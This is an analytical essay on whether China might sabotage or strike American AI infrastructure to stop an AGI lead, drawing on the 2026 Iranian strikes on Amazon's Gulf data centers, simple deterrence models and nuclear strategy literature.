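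The attacks knocked out two of the three zones that make up Amazon's UAE region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that Amazon separates these zones so that one can take over from another, but keeps them within 100 kilometers of each other for speed. This arrangement works well against a fire or power cut at one site, but less well against an enemy that can reach all of them.

Amazon's fences, guards and cameras did not help either, because it had designed them to stop intruders. Even so, Chan reports that the disruption appeared localized and limited, unlike some earlier AWS software failures that caused outages around the world.

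Repairs took much longer than the first reports suggested. On March 3, Amazon said that recovery at the UAE sites was progressing, but Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected it to be "prolonged". Iran hit Amazon's sites in the region several more times, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* later reported that the sites would need months of repairs.

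In September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). Some data stored only at those sites could not be recovered. Amazon was replacing the damaged infrastructure but gave no date for restoring service.

These losses were serious for the region but did not stop Amazon's wider expansion. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed operations elsewhere by using backups or copying data that was still accessible. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and had recently announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana.

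Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. Iran's aims differed from those of a state trying to prevent a power shift. The Modern War Institute article describes the attacks as punishment for American companies and their local customers, and as a threat of more damage if Iran's demands were not met.

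Iran's attacks on data centers are an uncertain guide to what China could do, because they were easier for Iran than a peacetime strike on American territory would be for China. Iran was already at war, so attacking data centers as well probably added little to the retaliation it faced. Its targets were also nearby.

The third difference would favor an attacker. Banks can often move their data to another region, but a company training a frontier model needs a huge number of working specialized chips. One of Amazon's business partners told Haranas that such computing capacity was already scarce. An attack on large training campuses might therefore slow AI progress more than the damage in the Gulf suggests, if an attacker could reach them.

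Governments and companies may learn from the attacks before anyone tries that. The UAE was considering underground data centers by September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Delaney thinks the United States might respond to an attack by moving AI development underground or spreading training over many sites. This would take time and money, so even a poor strike could help China if it made American companies work less efficiently for years.

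### Would the loss of Taiwan's chip plants stop American AI?

China's forces have a much better chance of reaching Taiwan than of reaching Texas. American companies depend on Taiwan's plants for the advanced chips in new AI data centers. If a war destroyed these plants or cut them off, no other country could replace them quickly. TSMC, the largest Taiwanese chipmaker, already makes some advanced chips in Arizona, but new plants take years to build and equip.

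Losing these plants would affect American AI gradually, because the chips already in data centers would keep working. If American capacity would otherwise have doubled every year, a complete halt in supply would leave the country with half its planned capacity after one year and a quarter after two. Researchers could still train better models on existing chips by improving their algorithms.

The United States would also keep its head start. Even if American computing capacity stopped growing and China's doubled every year, China would need almost three years to close the sevenfold gap.

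China might not be able to grow that fast after a war over Taiwan, because it is more exposed to disruptions in the chip supply. Even if China captured Taiwan's chip plants intact, they might be useless, because they depend on foreign equipment, materials and technical support. China's AI companies could therefore lose access to chips at the same time as their American rivals.

Because the effect would be slow, stopping production of new chips would probably come too late if Chinese leaders expected a decisive American breakthrough within months. The shortage could matter much more if they acted several years earlier, but they would then have to risk a war before they knew whether the breakthrough was coming.

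An attack on Taiwan would also be much harder to keep limited than sabotage. China would be destroying some of the most valuable industry on an island it claims as its own, and it would probably face sanctions and a war with the United States. A blockade might halt the factories without destroying them, because they depend on imported energy, but it would still be an act of war. China's military is strong near Taiwan, but China could still expect to lose more from an attack there than from a covert attack in the United States.

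But Taiwan also matters to Chinese leaders for reasons unrelated to AI. Let T be the expected value of the non-AI gains. The strike condition then becomes s(H − L) + T > R. If R is 0.2 and stopping the AI shift for good is worth 0.175, China would attack if T exceeded 0.025. If the war only delayed AI by two years, worth 0.017, T would have to exceed 0.183.

Fear of American AI is therefore more likely to tip a close decision toward war over Taiwan than to cause one by itself. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to worsen existing tensions and make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war. Historians might long disagree about whether the preventive motive was the main cause of such a war.

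Data centers in the region could give China other opportunities. The Modern War Institute article notes that companies are building them in southern Taiwan, away from the capital and the northern ports, where most analysts expect an invasion to concentrate. Chinese planners might want to seize these sites and use the equipment. In Malaysia, where both American and Chinese companies have invested heavily, Beijing might use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to data centers. That would be far less risky than a strike, but it would affect only a small part of the American AI industry.

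### How could the United States discourage an attack?

Mueller groups the leader's defenses into three approaches: protect, threaten and reassure. In the strike condition, protection lowers s, threats raise R, and reassurance raises L by giving the laggard a better future if it does not attack.

#### Protection

The United States could protect its AI industry by defending, concealing or reinforcing important sites, or by keeping spare capacity elsewhere. In the earlier example, cutting the strike's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the laggard's gain from 0.175 to 0.07. Being able to rebuild quickly would also help by shortening the delay after a successful strike.

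Mueller notes that the leader must pay most of these costs in advance. Tight security and duplicate facilities can also slow AI research, and private companies may resist paying for protection against an attack they do not expect. Incomplete protection may achieve little, since the attacker can target any weak point that remains. Mueller therefore recommends testing the whole system from an attacker's point of view, because the most important weaknesses might not be obvious.

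#### Threats

The United States already has forces that could punish China severely for a large attack. Mueller thinks small or ambiguous attacks are harder to deter, because American leaders might not know who was responsible or might not want to risk a war over them. Explicit red lines can make a threat more believable, but the attacker can also learn from them how far it can safely go.

Threatening to retaliate against China's AI industry might not be enough to deter an attack. A state that is losing the AI race could accept damage to its own program if its rival's suffered more. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen. The United States would have to threaten punishment beyond AI, and China might doubt that it would carry out the threat.

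The location of data centers could affect how believable the threat is. Mueller notes that placing likely targets near civilians can make escalation seem more likely. Delaney proposes remote sites for anyone who wants mutual sabotage to restrain the race, because attacks there would kill fewer people. Companies seem to be moving toward remote sites for commercial reasons. According to the Modern War Institute article, they plan to build 67% of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

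#### Reassurance

China would have less to gain from an attack if it expected to live reasonably well under American leadership in AI. In the example, raising L from 0.05 to 0.25 would reduce the gain from striking to 0.075, about the same effect as the improvement in protection. To raise L, the United States could share some technology, allow more transparency or develop AI jointly with Chinese companies. Mueller also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military, though companies seeking investment have strong reasons to do so.

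Some ways of reassuring China could make the United States less secure. Sharing technology might make China less fearful but better able to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed leaving American AI infrastructure vulnerable so that rivals can trust the United States not to seek dominance. Mueller doubts that this would be easy, because the industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Leaving the infrastructure vulnerable would also expose the United States to attackers with no interest in a stable balance.

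#### The "Rideout" proposal

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) put resilience first. Their strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to make its AI industry better able to survive an attack and to develop ways of countering the AI-enabled weapons its rivals may build. They present this as a way to avoid disaster during the transition to AGI, whoever gets there first, and do not propose winning the race or slowing it down.

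Unlike threats, resilience does not depend on identifying the attacker. It also gives the United States little new ability to attack China, so it should cause less alarm than a buildup of missiles. Mazarr likewise favors resilience, combined with mutual restraint and assurances.

But a more resilient American AI industry would also be harder to stop if the United States did seek dominance. Chinese leaders who feared that outcome might think the program would end their last chance to prevent it. Because new sites and spare capacity would take years to build, they could be tempted to strike before the work was finished, as Japan did before American reinforcements reached the Pacific.

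## How do nuclear weapons change the calculation?

Nuclear weapons make a preventive strike on American AI much riskier for China, because the United States could destroy China's cities in response. China's own nuclear weapons also give it less reason to strike. They would still protect it from invasion if it lost the AI race, unless AI made them useless.

### How a second-strike capability affects the laggard

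A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. This requires weapons that an enemy can't find or can't destroy. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, say that Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles around by road.

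The American second-strike capability raises China's expected cost of war (k in the earlier model). Suppose a conventional war would cost China 0.3 times the value of what is at stake, and a nuclear war would cost it 3 times that value, because it would destroy much that the two states were not disputing. If the war has a 10% chance of turning nuclear, its expected cost rises from 0.3 to 0.57. China would then need a 62% chance of winning to justify an attack, instead of 35%, and a weaker state will rarely have such good odds.

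China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack makes losing the AI race less dangerous for it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that before nuclear weapons, a state's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with its enemy's. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, and would once have been helpless against a determined great power. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion.

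Fearon compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends partly on which side cares more. Economic growth from AI would not change this. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, but can't make it give way on the issues it cares about most.

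Nuclear weapons give a rival only limited protection against an AI leader. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win proxy wars and conflicts over lesser stakes, even against nuclear-armed rivals. China could therefore lose influence in the South China Sea, and perhaps its hopes of taking Taiwan, without losing its independence.

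In the earlier strike example, suppose nuclear weapons raise L, the laggard's share after the power shift, from 0.05 to 0.3. The gain from a strike that permanently stops the shift then falls from 0.175 to 0.05, so the laggard still loses by waiting, but much less.

### What would AI have to do to remove this protection?

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most conflicts without disrupting nuclear deterrence. It might have much better drones, for instance, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and could then decide their fate.

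The distinction between subnuclear dominance and a strategic monopoly matters to the laggard because the first leaves it able to retaliate. If an American cyberweapon could wreck China's power grid, American leaders would still have to consider whether China would answer with nuclear missiles. Only a strategic monopoly would fully remove that worry. Katzke and Futerman likewise think superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it could undermine a rival's threat of nuclear retaliation.

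Lalwani lists three ways a state could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles its rival fires back.

#### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is enormous and seawater blocks radar. Navies mostly have to listen for them, and modern submarines are very quiet. AI might find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellites that detect wakes on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow them.

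Winter-Levy doubts that tracking submarines this way would be reliable enough, because a navy can jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. But the United States tracked Soviet submarines quite well for part of the Cold War, when they were noisier and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open Atlantic. Chinese submarines must similarly pass between the islands of the first island chain to reach the open Pacific, though China can instead keep them close to home, in waters it can defend.

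Finding mobile launchers looks like a better task for AI, since it involves searching huge numbers of images for a few known vehicles. American planners wouldn't need an exact location, because they could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be. AI could make that area much smaller. China could respond with decoys, faster trucks and netting over roads, none of which requires advanced AI.

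#### Missile defense

Missile defenses have to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says a system the United States is discussing might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but an attacker can usually add decoys more cheaply than a defender can add interceptors.

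An imperfect defense could still matter in combination with a first strike, because it would have to stop only the missiles that survived.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

Fearon argues that to overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defense, and that it is unlikely to do either. He argues that some military problems will remain very hard however intelligent AI becomes, because the necessary information does not exist or the enemy can hide it.

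His main objection to a first strike is that nobody can test one. Thousands of steps would have to work together the first time, against submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons. The operators of an air traffic system, which is also complex, can learn from millions of flights. Planners of a first strike would have no such record, and their simulations would depend on assumptions that might be wrong.

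Suppose China had 100 launchers. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, one would survive on average, and if the chance were 90%, ten would. American leaders could not know beforehand which figure was right, and China could use the nine additional launchers to destroy several American cities.

China could also make the problem harder at fairly low cost. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that even a superintelligence may be unable in practice to do the computation needed to combine sensor data when there are many decoys. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Geist thinks AI could become a "fog of war machine" that helps states hide their weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same phrase for a possible threat to deterrence. Both could be right, because deception can conceal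 both attacks and targets.

Fearon proposes protecting nuclear systems from hacking by air-gapping them, or physically disconnecting them from outside networks. Some communications must still travel by radio, but operators could protect them with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Operators could also program missiles before launch so that the missiles needed no further instructions, though this would be dangerous. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government.

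A state that could no longer rely on its missiles could instead smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy cities, hide them on the seabed or release underwater drones near ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defenses. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, far from any hostile navy.

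Fearon admits that none of this would help against AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he thinks nuclear weapons might then be one of the smaller problems. He also accepts that AI could weaken today's deterrents for a time, and that the resulting arms race could be costly and dangerous. His conclusion applies to states that have configured their forces well, which China would have to keep doing as American AI improved.

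#### Could an AI lead make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the high cost of countermeasures has protected nuclear forces more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender will lose a race to build them. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the laggard's missiles stay expensive, the defender will win. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites over every ocean, swarms of underwater drones and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

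Pimpale's own figures suggest that a tenfold saving would be hard to reach. At two American rocket companies, research and overhead account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, and production for the rest. Even if AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, production would also have to become three to five times cheaper. Pimpale thinks some of this is possible because expensive components often contain cheap parts. For example, a device that helps satellites find their orientation can cost over $100,000, but its parts may cost only a few thousand.

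Cheaper weapons also do not answer Fearon's point about testing, because a president with ten times as many satellites would still have to risk losing several cities on a plan that nobody had tried. Pimpale's argument is stronger against the claim that a laggard can always keep up by adding decoys and missiles. If the AI gap lasted a decade, the laggard might run out of money before the leader.

The Soviet Union had a similar fear in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", to shield the United States from missiles. Soviet officials promised to put mines in space, coat missiles to deflect lasers and build more missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. Podvig (2013) writes that Moscow started several projects in the mid-1980s to develop missiles that could beat such a defense. *Did Star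 Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) presents Soviet documents that show serious concern about the program.

Moscow responded to the threat Star Wars posed to its deterrent by improving the deterrent rather than attacking the American laboratories. But it had a huge arsenal and plenty of time, and Star Wars never produced a workable defense. China might have a smaller arsenal and less time if American AI improved quickly.

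### Does the belief behind the race give China a reason to attack?

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. These people have to assume that superintelligence would give the country that builds it a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. But if both assumptions are true, China should see an American project as a threat to its survival, and may attack the project.

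The United States could avoid this danger if China didn't grasp what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no rival to race against. The United States could try to hide the project, but its energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. China might also hold off on attacking because it thought it could win the race. For that, the race would have to be very close, which would leave no time for safety.

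This shows that the United States can't expect both a decisive advantage and a calm rival. It is less clear that a weaker rival would attack. Katzke and Futerman accept that full-scale American nuclear retaliation would be about as threatening to China as American superintelligence. They think a limited attack might stay limited because the United States would also want to avoid nuclear war. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly turned to military conflict, though the players' own cities were not at risk.

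Katzke and Futerman assume that states put survival first, so it is worth asking what such a state would do. Let D be the chance that the leader destroys or subjugates the laggard if the laggard does nothing. As before, s is the chance that a strike stops this, and n is the chance that the strike leads to the laggard's nuclear destruction. If survival is all that matters, the laggard attacks when

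(1 − n)(1 − (1 − s)D) > 1 − D.

The left side is the laggard's chance of surviving if it attacks, and the right side is its chance if it does not. The table gives the highest risk of nuclear destruction the laggard would accept.

| Chance of destruction or subjugation without a strike (D) | If the strike has a 50% chance of success | If the strike has a 10% chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
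| 20% | 11% | 2% |
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 90% | 82% | 47% |

A laggard that is nearly sure it will be subjugated would accept enormous risks, even for a strike that would probably fail. In that sense, the argument applies to weak states as well as strong ones. But the table treats subjugation as equal to nuclear destruction. Some people took that view in the Cold War, when the slogan "Better dead than Red" was popular, but Chinese leaders may not share it.

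The worse leaders consider nuclear war to be, the less risk of it they will accept. In the earlier strike example, the risk of war that the laggard could accept to end the shift permanently would fall from 29% to about 6% if the war was nuclear and cost it 3. For a two-year delay, it could accept a risk of about 0.6%. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like, but can only guess what life would be like after a rival won the AI race.

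Military weakness also makes it harder to keep the war limited. After a Chinese strike on data centers, the United States could retaliate with conventional attacks on targets such as Chinese ships and air bases. If China were losing the conventional fight, it would have to accept defeat or threaten nuclear war. A stronger attacker might be able to end the fighting on acceptable terms without facing that choice.

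### Is the Cuban missile crisis a good precedent?

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a state going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as computing. But they think states might risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself.

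In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded their removal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew them after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis shows that a government may accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a change in the balance of power. But the United States was the stronger side, with a much larger nuclear arsenal and overwhelming forces around Cuba. It could stop Soviet ships without attacking Soviet territory, and its aircraft could photograph the missile sites to check that Moscow was removing the missiles as promised. China has no such advantages near the United States, and it would be much harder to confirm that the United States had stopped an AI project.

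The Soviet Union is a closer match for a weaker laggard. It was far behind in long-range missiles and took a great risk to improve its position by secretly moving weapons closer to the United States. It withdrew them when the United States threatened war. Its conduct suggests that a weaker nuclear state might gamble to restore its deterrent, but is poor evidence that such a state would attack first.

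### Could China threaten nuclear war to stop an AI project?

China could try to stop an American AI project by threatening nuclear war, without attacking anything. Political scientists call this compellence, which means using threats to make another state change what it is doing. Deterrence means using threats only to keep another state from starting something new.

Nuclear weapons seem to be much better for deterrence than for compelling concessions. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied more than 200 compellent military threats between 1918 and 2001, and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from non-nuclear states. They argue that compellent threats work best when the challenger can seize what it wants or can carry out the threat with little harm to itself. China could not seize American AI with nuclear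 weapons, and using them would invite its own destruction.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this finding. In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that the threats fail partly because a challenger's survival is rarely at stake. A laggard facing a strategic monopoly might believe that its survival was at stake, which would make its threat more credible. Downes and Glaser (2024) argue in *Compelling with the Bomb* that most studies on both sides of this debate do not properly account for how states choose when to make threats. For example, a count of open threats would miss any success in which a state gave way before its rival had to threaten it openly.

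China could make its threat explicit. Survey experiments in *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) found that both elites and the public considered explicit nuclear threats more credible than ambiguous ones. They also found some evidence that automated launch systems made threats more credible or effective. But an automated system needs a clear trigger, such as nuclear explosions on Chinese soil. AI progress has no obvious equivalent, because companies improve their models in many small steps and no single step would seem worth a nuclear war.

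Such a threat would also contradict China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Katzke and Futerman note that China's recent buildup has cast some doubt on that policy. Abandoning it openly would show how seriously China took the danger but would also alarm every other nuclear power.

#### The smaller arsenal

Experts disagree about whether China's smaller arsenal would weaken its threat. Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought. The one dominant among academics holds that relative numbers don't matter much as long as some weapons would get through. The other, which has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20. Matthew Kroenig's statistical study *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* found that states with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win nuclear crises (discussed in CNAS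 2014).

The size of China's arsenal probably matters most if AI makes the United States better at finding Chinese weapons. An attack that would leave one of 100 launchers intact would leave three of 300. Missile defenses might stop a single missile but let through one of three. China also keeps most of its warheads in storage, so a surprise attack might destroy many of them before China could load them onto missiles.

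This makes a nuclear threat dangerous for China to make. If American leaders took the threat seriously, they would have a reason to destroy the Chinese arsenal before China could use it. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he thinks the danger grows in an intense crisis, when each side fears the other will strike first.

In the auction comparison, one advantage for China is that its leaders might care more about avoiding subjugation than Americans care about finishing an AI project a year or two earlier. If so, American leaders might agree to slow down before the risk became too high. But if China had already bombed American territory, the United States would be defending its homeland, and China could no longer assume that it cared more.

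### The laggard's dilemma

Goldstein and Salib argue that the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If it does not, they expect states to take great risks to restore it.

Nuclear weapons create a dilemma for a weaker laggard such as China. If China's nuclear deterrent will survive American AI, China has only a weak motive for preventive war. If the deterrent will not survive, the motive is strong, but China would have to attack before the American breakthrough it fears, when the United States could still retaliate with everything it has, including its existing nuclear arsenal.

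China faces less of a dilemma if it can strengthen its deterrent instead. Adding launchers, decoys and submarines would be far less dangerous than bombing data centers, and would address the fear of losing the ability to retaliate. China is already enlarging its arsenal. Pimpale expects this to work in the short term, but doubts that a laggard could afford it indefinitely. Once it could not, it would have to negotiate or try to close the AI gap by other means, including sabotage.

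Strengthening the deterrent also carries risks. Goldstein and Salib suggest that frightened states might let more people order a launch or build "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone stops them. Both would make an accidental or unauthorized launch more likely. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to use AI in more dangerous ways when they are less confident in their second-strike capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that AI-assisted military decisions could make major wars more likely. An unplanned nuclear war is therefore possible even if China avoids preventive war.

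Much depends on whether China can adapt as fast as American AI improves. If progress is slow, China can rebuild its deterrent and has little need to attack. If progress is very fast, China may not have time to rebuild, but it will also have little time to organize an attack. Pimpale thinks that attacking the AI industry would achieve little once the leader had trained sufficiently capable models. China could see the United States launching thousands of satellites or interceptors, but according to Winter-Levy, it might not notice if AI got much better at analyzing the intelligence the United States already collects.

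## Would China see the threat in time, and how likely is an attack?

A militarily weaker China would have to attack before the United States turned advanced AI into military power, when there would still be little evidence of the danger. So far, Chinese experts do not seem to expect a sudden defeat in AI. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that Chinese threats and sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. This estimate includes successful cyberattacks, so it is not a forecast of war.

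### Why must a weaker laggard decide early?

As the leader's AI improves, its defenses improve too, and a strike becomes less likely to succeed. Over the same period, the laggard gets better evidence of the threat. Several years before a breakthrough, it has only forecasts and test scores. By the time it can see new weapons in service, it may be too late to stop them.

The earlier strike condition, s(H − L) > R, assumed that the power shift was certain to come unless the laggard stopped it. Let b be the laggard's estimate of the chance that this is true. If the danger isn't real, the laggard would have kept H anyway, and an attack brings it only retaliation. It should therefore strike only if

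b > R / [s(H − L)].

The table keeps H at 0.4 and L at 0.05 and assumes that a successful strike ends the shift permanently. The figures are illustrative.

| Chance that a strike succeeds | How sure the laggard must be if retaliation costs 0.04 | How sure it must be if retaliation costs 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 13% | 32% |
| 50% | 23% | 57% |
| 20% | 57% | Even certainty is not enough |
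| 10% | Even certainty is not enough | Even certainty is not enough |

A weak state needs much better evidence of a danger to justify a strike than a strong state does. A strong state has a good chance of success and little to fear from retaliation, so it may have reason to strike even at a danger it thinks unlikely. The weak state also needs its evidence before the leader's defenses improve.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach a similar result for states that try to shift the balance of power by investing in arms. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If the investment is hard to detect, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present its rival with a finished capability. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars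 are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming. Their example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program was found.

Satellites can show American data centers but not the algorithms inside them. Uncertainty about American AI could tempt China to strike on suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq. But the United States was far stronger than Iraq and did not expect serious retaliation.

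Military weakness also limits what transparency can achieve. In Debs and Monteiro's account, transparency keeps the peace because the threat of preventive war makes a large, rapid shift in power too dangerous to attempt. If China can't make that threat believable, the United States can build powerful AI openly. There may still be no war, but only because China has no good way to start one. American companies also have commercial reasons to keep developing AI, so a threat that would stop a secret weapons program might not stop them.

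### Is a fast or a slow advance more dangerous?

Whether the laggard can safely wait for better evidence depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger is real, and expects to know for certain in a year. A strike now has a 50% chance of success. If a successful strike is worth 0.35 when the danger is real, and retaliation would subtract 0.04, striking now is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.35 − 0.04, or about 0.013.

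If the laggard waits, it can find out whether the danger is real before deciding to strike, and it avoids provoking retaliation in the 70% of cases where the danger is not real. If AI advances slowly, the chance of success might fall only to 45%. Waiting is then worth 0.3 × (0.45 × 0.35 − 0.04), or about 0.035, which is better than striking now. If AI advances fast and the chance of success falls to 5%, a later strike would not be worth the retaliation, so waiting is worth nothing.

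| | If retaliation costs 0.04 | If retaliation costs 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow advance (success falls from 50% to 45%) | Wait, and strike if the danger is real | Wait, and strike if the danger is real |
| Fast advance (success falls from 50% to 5%) | Strike now | Never strike |

A fast AI advance pushes a lagging state that can withstand retaliation to strike on weak evidence. It makes a state that expects heavy retaliation less likely to strike, because that state can't justify an attack while the danger is uncertain and has lost its chance by the time it is sure.

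Delaney also thinks the speed of AI progress matters. If AI improves too quickly, China may not notice the danger in time. If it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive strategic advantage, partly because China could keep up by copying or following American work. Delaney expects a pace between these, with the crucial advances taking months to years, which would probably give China time to respond.

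But better evidence may never arrive. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others. That would leave no obvious point at which to attack, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), likewise warns that AGI's arrival might not be a distinct or observable event.

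Delaney suggests that the United States might even exploit this by expanding its computing capacity and training runs in small steps, none of them alarming enough to provoke China. But Delaney adds that a threat can deter without a precise trigger. NATO has not specified exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a member to shoot it down, and Russia is probably more cautious as a result. Mazarr worries more that each side might watch the other's AI so nervously that it mistakes an ordinary advance for the decisive one.

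### Is ambiguity itself the main danger?

Expert forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, so a worried government would have little basis for judging how soon to expect it. In a September 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assumed that AGI could arrive in the early to mid-2030s, and Sarah Kreps put it 15 to 30 years away.

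Kreps argues that this uncertain period before AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. The argument starts from the security dilemma, described by the political scientist Robert Jervis, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. If a state can't tell whether a rival's new capability is meant for defense or attack, it tends to assume the worst. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and had repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse because it is harder to observe than missiles.

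Kreps therefore thinks faster progress could be safer if it is open enough for rivals to track. Governments would need to see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, but companies would not have to publish their models. Once AGI existed, leaders could use it to simulate crises and learn how a rival might interpret their actions.

The main objection is Brundage's view that the pressure to go faster leads companies to neglect safety and security. The collection's editors add that the same pressure may make companies and governments less open. If so, a faster race would shorten the ambiguous period but make it harder for China to tell what is happening during it.

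Openness calms a rival only if what it reveals is reassuring. If China were the weaker side, uncertainty would give it a reason to hold back, but clear evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage would give it the certainty it needed to justify an attack. Kreps's argument is therefore more convincing about accidental crises, in which neither side wants a war, than about a deliberate preventive attack.

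A crisis simulation shows how easily a conflict could start by accident. In the simulation, which Swaine (2026) recounts in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, the American team believed it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If experienced participants can misread visible military moves, governments could misread progress in AI even more badly.

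### What do Chinese leaders believe about AGI?

Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the risk of war depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it is or what it can do. China will not attack to prevent a danger that its leaders don't believe in, even if it is real. But they could attack if they wrongly believe that American AI is about to make China's nuclear weapons useless.

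Exercises at RAND support Mueller's point. Participants advised the American government on how to respond to a new AGI, and those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). All the participants faced the same scenario, so their beliefs about the technology helped to determine how much risk they would take. Chinese officials might react differently, however.

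The evidence suggests that Beijing is interested in AGI but not preoccupied with it. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government, but that it is not the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. Chinese policy documents mostly emphasize using AI. For example, the government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets a target of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027.

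Mazarr reports that, according to most studies of official Chinese views, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound disadvantage approaching. They regard the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. They also expect China's open models to win it influence abroad. A state that sees the contest this way has little reason to risk a war over the next American model.

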